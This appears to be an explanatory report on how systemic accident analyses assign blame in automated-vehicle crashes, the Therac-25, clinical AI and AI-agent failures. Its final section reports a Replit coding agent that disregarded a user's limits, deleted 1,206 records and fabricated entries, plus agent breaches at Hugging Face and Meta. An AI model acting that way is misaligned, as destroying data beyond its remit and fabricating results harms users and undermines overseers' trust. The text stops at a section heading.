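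The AcciMap made the clearest difference on the third question, because it does not single out a principal cause. It also added Uber's dispute with California, the competition between companies and the possible role of standards bodies. These factors help explain why the car was on that road, but it is harder to show that any of them made the crash more likely, because a company with permits and better standards might still not have watched its cabin videos.

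The NTSB had reached systemic answers to the first and fourth questions by other means. Its investigators assessed Uber against the safety management system, a framework that aviation regulators promote and that has four parts: policy, risk management, checks on whether safeguards work, and training and communication. This led them to look beyond the operator's phone use to Uber's lack of a safety plan, and then to the regulators who had not asked for one. They could do this because Uber gave them its data, its records and access to its staff.

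A full CAST analysis might have added something on the second question. Neither Stanton nor the NTSB reports what the operator thought the car would do if somebody stepped into its path, or whether she knew that Volvo's automatic braking was off and that Uber's own system would wait a second before braking.

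## What do systemic analyses of other automated-vehicle accidents find?

Studies of other automated-vehicle accidents recommend quite different remedies, partly because the researchers chose different categories before they examined any crash. Stanton co-wrote three of these studies, so rival schools of thought cannot explain all of the difference.

*Learning lessons for automated vehicle design* (Read, O'Brien and colleagues, 2022) makes the widest comparison, using AcciMaps to study automation-related accidents in several kinds of transport, including rail and shipping. An AcciMap has rows for governments, regulators and companies, so analysts consider them from the start. According to *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026), a study of the Tempe crash, Read and colleagues also noted that analysts trying to predict hazards had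 not yet considered risks across the whole system.

### Nine themes about drivers

In *What can we learn from Automated Vehicle collisions?*, Merriman, Plant and colleagues (2021) started with nine themes, identified in an earlier literature review, that training for drivers of automated vehicles should cover. They looked for these themes in five well-known collisions and drew a diagram of how the themes were connected in each.

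The analyses consistently found that drivers' attitudes were linked to how much they trusted the automation and how accurately they understood it. The automation also left drivers with too little to do, which made them worse at monitoring the car and the road. Merriman and colleagues recommended training that covers all nine themes.

Training might correct a driver's false belief about what a car can do. It is harder to see how training would help a driver who has too little to do, because that problem comes from how work is divided between person and machine. The Uber operator in Tempe, for example, had been trained and still looked at her phone. An analyst who began with themes about design could have used the same finding to recommend dividing the work differently, or building a car that checks whether its driver is watching the road.

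Merriman and colleagues chose the nine themes in advance, so finding them in five collisions shows only that the themes are relevant, although the researchers say their analysis validated them. It does not show that training would have prevented the collisions, or that training would work better than changing the cars. The researchers were open about their interest in training, and IAM RoadSmart, a British charity that offers driving courses, partly funded the study.

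Categories can also limit what statistics reveal. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* covers news reports from January 2015 to August 2025 and sorts contributing factors into those related to people, vehicles and roads. Distracted driving was a factor in 28.7 per cent of the crashes involving low-level automated vehicles, compared with 9.8 per cent of those involving other motor vehicles. Automation may encourage distraction, or people prone to distraction may be more likely to buy and use it. The categories have no obvious place for a manufacturer's decision to let drivers look away for a minute at a time. About 80 per cent of the automated-vehicle crashes had only one recorded factor, which may be because news reports leave out other factors.

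### Was the 2016 Tesla crash a designer's error?

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S drove into a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, found no design defect. It concluded that human error was the main cause, and speculated that the driver had been distracted for an extended period.

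In *Driver error or designer error*, Banks, Plant and Stanton asked why the driver had felt able to stop watching. They used the Perceptual Cycle Model, which the psychologist Ulric Neisser published in 1976. In this model, people's expectations guide what they look at and do, and what they then perceive confirms or changes those expectations. These expectations play much the same role as the process model in CAST.

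The driver had owned the car for about nine months and had posted videos of himself testing Autopilot. On his last journey, Autopilot was on for about 37 minutes, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. It gave him seven visual warnings, each after 60 seconds without his hands on the wheel. After six of them, a warning sounded 15 seconds later, and each time he then touched the wheel for one to three seconds.

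Banks and colleagues argue that months of reliable driving had given the driver a mistaken idea of what Autopilot could do. A system that works 99.9 per cent of the time gives its driver little reason to expect the remaining failures. They suggest that the main cause was "designer error", because the design allowed him to disengage for so long. The phrase comes from Alphonse Chapanis, who studied why wartime bomber pilots retracted the landing gear when they meant to retract the flaps.

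The warnings are evidence both for and against this view. The car warned the driver seven times to hold the wheel, so he almost certainly knew the rule. But each time it accepted a brief touch, which may have taught him that this was all he had to do. The NTSB later criticised Tesla for how it checked whether drivers were engaged and for allowing Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

This account explains the overseer's conduct more fully than Stanton's AcciMap of the Tempe crash did. However, it relies on inference because nobody could interview the driver, and Banks and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot validate it. Their finding of "designer error" moves the principal cause from the driver to the designers, but they treat the designers much as NHTSA treated the driver. Their diagrams include the driver and Autopilot but nobody at Tesla, so they do not explain why the designers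 thought a touch on the wheel was an adequate check, or who approved it.

After the crash, Tesla began disabling Autopilot for the rest of a drive if the driver ignored its warnings. Banks and colleagues still doubted that people could reliably monitor such a system. They suggested that manufacturers might do better to focus on cars that do not need a driver to watch them.

### San Francisco, October 2023

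An empty robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street on 2 October 2023. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the crash in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) and described the main lessons in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024).

The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross at the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed in front of the robotaxi, but oncoming traffic stopped her in the Nissan's lane.

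| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.9 before | She entered the crosswalk, and the robotaxi was travelling at about 5.5 mph |
| 5.3 before | She left the robotaxi's lane, and its speed had reached about 13.5 mph |
| 4.8 before | The robotaxi's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software did not consider that possibility |
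| 2.9 before | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph |
| 2.0 before | The robotaxi stopped tracking her reliably |
| 0.78 before | She entered the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0.25 before | The software ordered the car to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 after | The robotaxi stopped with her underneath it |
| 1.83 after | It began to pull over, dragging her |
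| Within 5 after | Remote staff connected to the car while it was still moving |
| 8.8 after | It came to rest about 20 feet further on, with a tyre on her legs |

She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

Koopman identifies several chances to prevent or reduce the harm. The robotaxi could have slowed down while the pedestrian was in its lane. Instead it more than doubled its speed, because it predicted she would be out of the way in time. It could have treated the likely collision in the next lane as a danger to itself. It could also have braked as soon as she entered its lane, which would have narrowly avoided hitting her. Koopman accepts that no real system reacts instantly, but thinks even a slightly faster response would probably have reduced her injuries.

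The last chance to prevent further harm came after the car had first stopped. Its software had lost track of the pedestrian and mistook the impact for a side impact, so the car pulled over as it was programmed to. One of its side cameras had her legs in view throughout, but the software did not recognise them as part of a trapped person. The car stopped early only because a wheel was slipping against her body. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

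Some of these criticisms may partly reflect hindsight. Cruise employees called the sequence an "insane hypothetical", and few engineers would have thought of a second car throwing a pedestrian from one lane into another. But two of the criticisms don't depend on that sequence. California already required drivers to slow down for anyone in a crosswalk. Engineers could also have foreseen that a car might hit someone and be unable to determine where they were, in which case the safest response is to stay still.

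Koopman suspects that Cruise made its cars pull over quickly because the cars had angered the city by blocking traffic and emergency crews. That would be a good example of the pressures Rasmussen described, with a remedy for one problem creating another. But the only reason given in the official account is to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. An AcciMap would therefore have to show the link from public complaints to the pull-over rule as unconfirmed, with a dashed line.

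### What the remote staff could and could not do

Cruise's remote assistants, who were contractors in Arizona, helped only when a car's software sent them a request. They did not drive the cars or watch them continuously. After the impact, this car sent a request but started moving without waiting for a response. By the time anyone in Arizona could see what was happening, the dragging was well under way.

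Their conduct after the crash is harder to explain. Neither Cruise nor its contractors appear to have called the emergency services, though the remote staff knew the car had hit a pedestrian. A bystander called about two minutes after the crash. Cruise's incident team classed the crash as a "minor" collision, based on the remote centre's description, and did not raise it to the highest level for two hours.

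One remote assistant reported seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the car's hood and hearing the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Their accounts might have explained the "minor" label. But according to software engineer Luu's notes on the outside investigators' report, the investigators learned of these statements only after Cruise had cut its workforce in December. One assistant then declined an interview, and the other did not reply.

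Koopman found that communication broke down between the remote centre, the contractors at the scene and Cruise's own staff. The contractors saw blood and skin on the road, which suggested that the car had moved after hitting the pedestrian. Cruise's employees apparently did not learn of the dragging until an engineer looked at data from the remote centre and posted a message at 3:45 the next morning.

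### Who took the blame at Cruise?

Cruise blamed people outside the company, emphasising that the Nissan had hit the pedestrian first and that she had crossed against the signal. The Nissan's driver was at fault for the first collision, but had no part in the robotaxi then driving on with the pedestrian underneath it.

By the morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Cruise showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging began. Managers intended to show regulators the full video and let it "speak for itself", but connection problems may have interrupted it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. When the safety and engineering teams asked whether to take the fleet off the road, the chief executive and chief operating officer said no, according to Luu. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. The company then recalled 950 vehicles, the chief executive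 resigned, and Cruise cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

Cruise paid the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm blamed "poor leadership", mistakes of judgement and a hostile attitude to regulators. Its report ranks management first, as a systemic analysis might, but the findings concern what managers told regulators about the crash. The report does not examine their decisions to remove safety drivers from the cars or to let a car move by itself after hitting something.

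The lawyers' report and an accompanying technical root cause analysis by the engineering firm Exponent both explicitly exclude safety engineering and operational safety practices. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, and listed the car's failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might return to its lane as a contributing factor. As in the Moerdijk explosion, everything could work as designed and still cause harm. But because safety engineering was out of scope, neither report could examine how Cruise came to approve the design.

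Koopman fills part of the gap by using the facts in the two reports to ask what went right, what went wrong and what companies could learn. His list covers the software, the remote centre, the crisis team and senior managers, although he does not use CAST or AcciMap. He says less about why people made the decisions he criticises, because his sources rarely explain them. Those sources were also partly redacted, and he advises readers to assume that they present Cruise as favourably as possible.

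He recommends, among other things, keeping a safety driver in the car while the technology is still developing. He thinks a driver would probably have prevented the dragging and might have prevented the first impact. The claim about the dragging is stronger, because a driver who had just felt the car hit somebody would only have had to press a button to keep it still, though they would have had to do so almost at once. To avoid the first impact, the driver would have had to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, which the operator in Tempe failed to do.

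### Robotaxis and school buses

Remote staff have since become more prominent in the record. In January 2026, a robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. According to the NTSB, the car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles in all passed the bus during that stop, and nobody was hurt.

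A headline in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), soon presented the remote assistant's answer as the officially determined cause. But the NTSB had released only preliminary facts and still listed the investigation as ongoing in April. The human overseer was now about a thousand miles from the car, but the explanation was still that the overseer "failed to notice."

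A CAST investigator would ask what the assistant saw, since the camera's view might have been poor or the picture might have arrived late. The assistant may also have had only a few seconds to answer, or several cars to help at once. The investigator would also ask why Waymo let a one-word answer from an assistant in another state release a car that had correctly stopped. Because a wrong "no" could have killed a child and a wrong "yes" would only have delayed the passenger briefly, a cautious designer might have required more than a single answer before the car moved.

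The incident was also part of a pattern. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had recalled its vehicles in December 2025, after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. The defect could cause a car to slow or stop for a school bus and then drive past it. Waymo said it had finished updating the software by 17 November 2025, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

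The passes continued, and the NTSB took up another Austin case from 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In November NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked, in an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles. Coglianese (2026) reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents NHTSA was reviewing had happened after the update.

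NHTSA's inquiry starts with the software, whereas the headline started with the assistant, and neither is enough on its own. If assistants gave wrong answers in several of the cases, updating the driving software alone would not have solved the problem. If the cars usually passed buses without asking anyone, the assistant's mistake explains only one incident. NHTSA says it will determine what caused the incidents and whether the remedy is adequate, so its inquiry could settle this.

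Besides its problems with school buses, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A recall is a remedy aimed at the company, so it satisfies the fourth comparison question. But a recall can repair a defect without anyone explaining how the defect got through testing.

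### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a nine-year-old who was crossing the road in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. The child fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the car stopped almost immediately. Unlike Cruise's remote staff, Waymo's remote assistant called 911 and only later directed the car to the side of the road.

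This procedure is close to what Koopman recommended after the Cruise crash, though there is no evidence that Waymo adopted it for that reason. The circumstances were also much easier than in the Cruise crash, since the child was visibly clear of the car. Five days later, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (NHTSA, 2026). The useful question in that case may be about speed near a school rather than about any remote assistant.

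### Do robotaxi investigators use CAST or AcciMap?

There is no sign that federal investigators use either method. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, a list updated in April 2026, mentions neither. It listed only two completed investigations, of the Tempe crash and of a 2017 collision involving a low-speed shuttle in Las Vegas. In Las Vegas, as in Tempe, the board looked beyond the vehicle, examining the operating procedures and how people had designed and approved the test.

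The Austin investigation could show whether the NTSB treats a remote assistant the same way it treated the operator in Tempe. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

In Britain, the RAC Foundation's *Road collision investigation project* (2022) recommended introducing ActorMaps and AcciMaps nationally for road safety investigations, along with standard lists of factors and continuing training for investigators. It suggested that incidents involving automated vehicles could be one priority. It also called for evidence that the approach is effective.

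## What do systemic analyses show about clinical AI and computerised treatment?

More than a decade before she proposed STAMP, Nancy Leveson co-wrote *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993). It examines a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, severely injuring or killing each of them. The machine ran on conventional software rather than AI, but nobody appears to have published an equally thorough analysis of a clinical AI failure.

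### How the Therac-25 harmed patients

The machine's maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), designed it to treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, the machine fired a very strong electron beam at a metal target. If the strong beam came on when the target was not in place, it hit the patient directly.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, physical devices that stop the beam when the parts are in the wrong position. AECL reused software from its earlier machines in the Therac-25 but left out the interlocks and relied on the software to check the positions. The Therac-20 had the same software error that later caused two overdoses at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, but its interlocks limited the consequences.

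Years of use had therefore made the old software look safer than it was. Leveson and Turner call it naive to assume that extensive use makes reused software safe, because safety is a property of the whole system, not the software alone. According to Wilfrid Laurier University's *The Therac-25 Incidents*, AECL's first safety analysis left out the software, although safety depended almost entirely on it.

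In the first Tyler accident, in March 1986, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She noticed and corrected the letter within seconds, but the software could miss a correction made that quickly. The machine soon stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The only explanation the hospital had for this code was "dose input 2", and the screen showed a dose far below the one intended. The operator pressed the key to proceed. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor and the intercom were not working that day.

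### What "operator error" would have hidden

An incident form could have recorded, roughly accurately, that the operator mistyped a prescription and ignored an error message. But error messages were so common that operators learned very little from them. Leveson and Turner quote an operator involved in one of the overdoses who had stopped worrying about malfunctions because most had nothing to do with safety. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 malfunctions on some days. The operator had also learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

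AECL believed much the same. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it suspected a faulty switch and modified its machines. One of the modified machines was in Yakima, Washington, where a woman developed a striped red burn on her hip that December. AECL told the hospital that neither the machine nor an operator's error could have caused the burn. Leveson and Turner recount that nobody acknowledged that the machine had malfunctioned until later accidents had been explained.

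The Tyler operator then helped to find the fault. After a second patient received an overdose there in April 1986, she and the hospital's physicist worked out how to reproduce Malfunction 54 by making the correction quickly. AECL's engineers had not managed to reproduce it. If the hospital had dismissed her for ignoring the message, it would have lost the person who knew exactly what she had typed and how fast.

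The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective in May 1986 and asked AECL for a plan to correct it. Hospitals kept using the machine while the FDA and AECL negotiated, and in January 1987 a different software error gave a second Yakima patient an overdose. Leveson and Turner still call the FDA's response "impressive", given its inexperience with computerised devices, and say AECL was slow to act until its customers forced it to. The praise seems generous, though they point out that banning a machine that also saves lives is a hard decision.

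Attributing an accident to "software error" can leave almost as much unexplained as attributing it to "operator error". Most earlier accounts of the accidents had attributed them to the software alone, and AECL had corrected each flaw as it was found without making the machine safe. A report that ranked the bug first would have passed the third comparison question, but it would not have explained why AECL had allowed a single bug to be enough to cause a lethal dose. The physical interlock was the more important remedy because it would have stopped the beam whichever bug or typing mistake came next.

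The interface also contributed, but Leveson and Turner treat it as a side issue. AECL had sped up data entry by letting operators confirm existing entries with the return key instead of retyping them. This made mistakes easier to miss, and an investigator could reasonably give the interface more weight than Leveson and Turner do. They recommend that engineers record the reasons for design decisions, so that nobody later removes a safeguard without knowing its purpose.

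The underlying confidence in software has lasted. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls those too.

### CAST and root cause analysis in surgery

Leveson, who developed CAST, applied it with Samost, Dekker and other colleagues to 30 adverse events in cardiovascular surgery at one large medical centre. These events did not involve AI. Their paper, *A Systems Approach to Analyzing and Preventing Hospital Adverse Events* (2016), compared the lessons from CAST with those that hospitals can get from typical root cause analysis (RCA).

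CAST traced the unsafe actions of individuals to the design of the system they worked in, rather than to negligence or incompetence. In the researchers' view, RCA rests on chains of events and gives investigators less help in finding such reasons. Unlike the RCA remedies, the CAST recommendations aimed to change the conditions in which staff make decisions, so that the same people would be more likely to decide well.

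The result supports CAST on the second comparison question, whether investigators explain the overseer's conduct. But CAST analysts start by assuming that people acted in ways that made sense to them, so it is not very surprising that they found no negligence. The finding would be more persuasive if the researchers had also said what evidence would have led them to find negligence. Comparing CAST with what typical RCA can reveal is also a weaker test than giving two separate teams the same evidence.

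*Application of CAST to hospital adverse events* (O'Neil, 2014), a master's thesis that Leveson supervised, came closer to that test. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had written a realistic but fictionalised accident to train its staff in RCA, and had independently carried out an RCA of it. O'Neil analysed the same accident with CAST, found a broader set of causes and proposed more improvements. However, this was one analyst working on one training case, which did not involve AI. The extra causes could be real insights, or they could arise because CAST covers parts of the hospital that the case barely described.

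A thorough RCA can also identify causes well beyond the actions of the person nearest the harm. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's primer *Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a patient who underwent a heart procedure meant for someone with a similar name. The RCA found 17 errors, although an investigator could have simply blamed the nurse who sent the patient without a consent form. For example, the cardiology department's scheduling system identified patients by name, not record number. A junior neurosurgeon had suspected the mistake but did not challenge the cardiologists, because the procedure had reached a delicate point.

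The difference between the methods may therefore lie partly in how hospitals usually do RCA. Wong and Pawlicki report that hospitals had no standard method for RCA in the 1990s, and that some teams only brainstormed or asked five whys. Many looked for only one or a few causes, a mistake known as "root cause seduction". A hospital that paid for CAST training but gave its investigators only an afternoon for each case might get much the same results as it would with RCA.

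### Why hospitals keep recommending training

The remedies that hospitals choose are often weaker than the causes they find. ECRI (2017), a US patient safety organisation, summarised a review of 302 RCA reports that one large academic medical centre produced between 2001 and 2008. Investigators proposed a total of 731 remedies in 106 of these reports:

| Type of remedy | Share of the 731 remedies |
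|---|---|
| Training | 20 per cent |
| Changing a process | 19.6 per cent |
| Reinforcing a policy | 15.2 per cent |

ECRI notes that these common remedies were among the least likely to prevent a recurrence. Training and policy reminders, which together make up more than a third of the total, are meant to improve staff knowledge or compliance but don't change their equipment or workload. The RCA team repeatedly examined cases in which surgeons had left an object inside a patient, but such cases kept occurring.

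The review covers one hospital and is now old. Rare accidents can also recur after a useful remedy, so repetition alone does not prove the remedies failed. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality cites a more favourable 2013 study, in which VA facilities that carried out fewer than four RCAs had higher rates of adverse events than those that carried out more. The RCAs may have helped, or well-run hospitals may do more RCAs and also have fewer accidents.

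Training is attractive because a hospital can arrange it without anyone else's agreement, whereas it usually needs the vendor to change a screen.

### A false diagnosis in London

There appears to be no full CAST or AcciMap analysis of an individual accident involving clinical AI. The nearest is probably Walsh and Schulker's CAST of the algorithm that chose patients for extra care. They worked from published research rather than interviews with the people involved. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) includes an example causal analysis for one device, but mainly to help predict cyberattacks.

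Without such studies, the public explanation of a failure can be very short. In London, a man without diabetes received an invitation to a diabetic screening. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that his medical record contained a summary by Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health. The summary falsely listed diabetes and suspected heart disease, and it gave the address of a hospital that does not exist. According to Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, which the summary did not mention.

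An NHS representative said the man's GP practice made "limited use of supervised AI" and called the mistake a one-off case of human error. He told Nolan that a member of staff had spotted the false information but had been distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. Human oversight therefore failed at correcting the record, after the error had been noticed.

"Human error" covers only the member of staff. A systemic investigation would have to look at three other parties:

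- **The vendor.** Why did Annie invent an illness and an address, and why could a user save an uncorrected summary so easily?
- **The practice.** How many summaries did each person check, how often did colleagues interrupt them, and did anyone look at the record again before the practice acted on it?
- **The regulator.** Did anyone have to report the mistake, and would other practices using Annie have heard about it?

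The claim that the mistake was a one-off also needs evidence. The practice could have tested it by comparing a sample of Annie's other summaries with the original hospital letters. The patient found this error only because he received an invitation that made no sense, and a false entry that led to no invitation might have stayed in his record.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a study of a language model in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, which gives some idea of how often clinicians let an AI system's mistakes through. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 encounters, an existing risk was fully removed. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious harm that investigators linked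 to the tool.

The trial is reassuring about patients' health over the following 14 days, but the study of the notes raises doubts about oversight because it suggests that clinicians passed on more than half of the harmful recommendations. These counts cannot show why clinicians did so. They may have had too little time, lacked the knowledge to spot the problem or trusted a tool that was usually right.

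Explaining an AI system's output to clinicians may not be enough to keep them from following biased advice. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians, whose diagnoses were accurate less often, by 11.3 percentage points, when the AI system's advice was systematically biased. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the advice made no significant difference to this harm.

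### What reports to the FDA leave out

In the United States, manufacturers, importers and healthcare facilities must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices to the FDA. The agency publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to devices using AI or machine learning. Basic information was often missing, and more often than in reports on medical devices generally:

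| Information | Missing from AI device reports | Missing from device reports overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100 per cent | 90.1 per cent |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73 per cent | 43 per cent |
| When the event happened | 32 per cent | 21.9 per cent |
| The reporter's occupation | 30 per cent | 12.7 per cent |

An investigator who does not know where an event happened cannot find out how busy the ward was or how its staff had set up the software. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98 per cent of the reports, so the reports provide little information about most clinical AI. Even for those few devices, nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how often people used them.

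Each event in the database must also fit one of three main types: malfunction, injury or death. Babic and colleagues found two reports classed as deaths, and neither gave any reason to think that the device had killed the patient. In another case, a patient received a reassuring result from HeartFlow, a service that analyses heart scans, and later needed urgent treatment for severe chest pain. HeartFlow traced the false result to an analyst's mistake, not its software. Babic and colleagues conclude that "injury" was the wrong label, because the device had not caused the harm.

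A systemic investigator would object to drawing the line there. The patient's doctors received one wrong result, whether the software or the analyst had erred. To protect the next patient, the investigator would need to know why the analyst made the mistake and why nobody caught it. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that the database does not track mistakes by analysts and technicians or how human factors interact with the device. Among other measures, they propose better labelling, which they expect to reduce analysts' errors "massively". That seems optimistic, given how often hospitals have relied on telling people to be more careful.

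An earlier analysis, which Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, covered 266 reports on machine-learning devices from 2015 to 2021. Harm occurred in 16 per cent of the events. Only 7 per cent of events involved problems with how people used a device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm as problems with the device itself. Use problems may be more dangerous, or people may report them mainly when they have hurt somebody. Only 18 reports described use problems, and manufacturers wrote 241 of the 266 reports.

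Manufacturers have an obvious reason to blame users. One wrote that its "system and software functioned as designed" and that the event was a use error. In five other reports, people having heart attacks had checked themselves with a home heart monitor, which reported that their heart rhythm was normal. The manufacturer called these use errors because it had stated on the label that the device could not detect heart attacks. The label was accurate, but frightened people understandably took "normal" to mean that nothing was wrong.

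Some reports describe the conditions in which people worked. During the COVID-19 pandemic, someone planning a patient's radiotherapy at home on a small laptop screen accidentally clicked on a function that moved the target area. A second person reviewed and approved the plan without noticing, and the patient received a treatment in the wrong place. The report gives investigators a useful lead about the screen, but much less information about the reviewer, such as what that person could see or how many other plans they had to check.

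Decisions about buying a device are even harder to find. The hospital in the pharmacy case might report an injury, its date and a wrong dose that a pharmacist had approved. The form would not require the hospital to mention the two-minute checks, the missing colleague or its reasons for choosing that vendor, though it could include them in the free text.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that manufacturers had reported no safety assessment for 71.8 per cent of the devices it studied. A hospital that chose a poor product might therefore have had no published evidence that the product was poor.

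### New ways to review clinical AI failures

In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose collecting better evidence by adapting the meetings at which surgeons discuss deaths and complications without assigning blame. Clinicians would report what they asked the AI system, what it produced and what a safe answer would have been. Investigators could then add technical details such as the model's version and logs. If no logs existed, reviewers would treat that as a weakness for the hospital to correct.

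Reviewers classify each case by its trigger, the mechanism that produced the risk, the effect on care and the corrective action. In one example, a patient's pill bottle is wrongly labelled with instructions to take methotrexate every day. Taking a weekly dose every day can be dangerous, but the AI system accepts the instructions. The proposed remedies include an automatic check on dosing frequency and a pharmacist's review of risky refills.

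Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications in five such cases, which were illustrations rather than real accidents. The reviewers' initials match those of two of the framework's authors. The agreement shows that people who know the categories well can apply them consistently, but not that the categories lead to better explanations.

The framework also includes little about the clinicians who oversee the tool. The form does not cover how long they had to check the output or what they believed about the tool. In four of the five examples, the remedies include another review by a pharmacist, doctor or specialist. Such a review could help, but the reviewer becomes another overseer who needs enough time and the right information. The automatic dose check is a more reliable remedy because it also works on a busy shift.

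In *After harm involving AI*, Johnston, Adams and Kalra (2026) prefer to adapt the London Protocol, an existing method that hospitals use to study an incident as a "window on the system". They accept that it may be impossible to explain every internal step of an AI system. But investigators already reconstruct clinicians' decisions from the available evidence without being able to read their minds. Johnston and colleagues therefore think clinical AI may need new rules on keeping logs and giving investigators access to them, but not a separate kind of investigation.

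This is a good answer to the worry that AI is too opaque to investigate, but it does not settle whether existing methods need changes. Engineers could find the faulty code in the Therac-25, whereas a language model that invents a diagnosis may have no single line of code to correct. Kroll and colleagues ask whether STAMP's tools must change for systems that learn their behaviour from data instead of following written procedures. They also warn that people may mistake a detailed STAMP analysis for proof that a system is safe.

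The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients across England, may soon provide a real test. Its report *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* (2026) warned of unjustified variation in how companies design prescribing software, how hospitals buy it and how authorities regulate it. The report was not about AI, but it went beyond clinicians to cover the vendor, the hospital and the regulator, which the explanation of the London case left out.

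In August 2026 HSSIB began investigating AI scribes, which listen to consultations and write the clinical notes. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a note that falsely recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, a drug the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A busy clinician can easily sign such a note because it reads as smoothly as a correct one.

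HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says the investigation will examine how scribes have harmed or might harm patients, and how people understand who is accountable for their safety. It will use an analysis framework developed for AI systems in general. HSSIB has already found signs that the routes for reporting AI incidents are too immature to reveal new risks reliably, so its investigators may have to find many of the cases themselves. They expect to report in summer 2027.

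## Whom or what do reviews of AI-agent failures blame?

A clinician still has to sign the notes written by the AI scribes that HSSIB is investigating, but AI agents can act without waiting for approval. When an agent causes harm, people can blame the agent as well as whoever was supposed to supervise it. Saying that an agent "went rogue" can end an inquiry as quickly as saying that a pharmacist failed to notice an error.

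The best-documented failure is the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI, whose agents carried it out, published a long technical report. Hugging Face published its own account, and two independent research groups examined how the agents had behaved. There is much less published material to compare for other failures.

### Orders in capital letters

Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, retells a story from Fortune about a coding agent made by the software company Replit. In July 2025, an investor was using the agent to build a prototype on top of a database of contacts. The investor had set limits and written the key ones in capital letters. The agent did well enough for eight days, but on the ninth it deleted 1,206 records of executives and fabricated thousands of entries.

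The agent was able to delete the records because it had permission to. Removing that permission would have prevented the loss whatever the agent did, whereas the investor's instructions in capital letters relied on the agent to obey them. Blaming the agent for disobeying, or the investor for trusting it, leaves out this cause. A review that stops at disobedience therefore doesn't identify a useful change for anyone to make.

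Amazon reportedly blamed user error for an outage at its cloud service, AWS, that people linked to the company's coding tool Kiro. That may be accurate if an employee gave the tool too much access. But a systemic investigator would also ask who set the default permissions, whether a second person had to approve the change, and what the employee expected Kiro to do.

In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*. The detection time doesn't show what the overseers could see or who had given the agent access to the data.

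### The user as a safety mechanism

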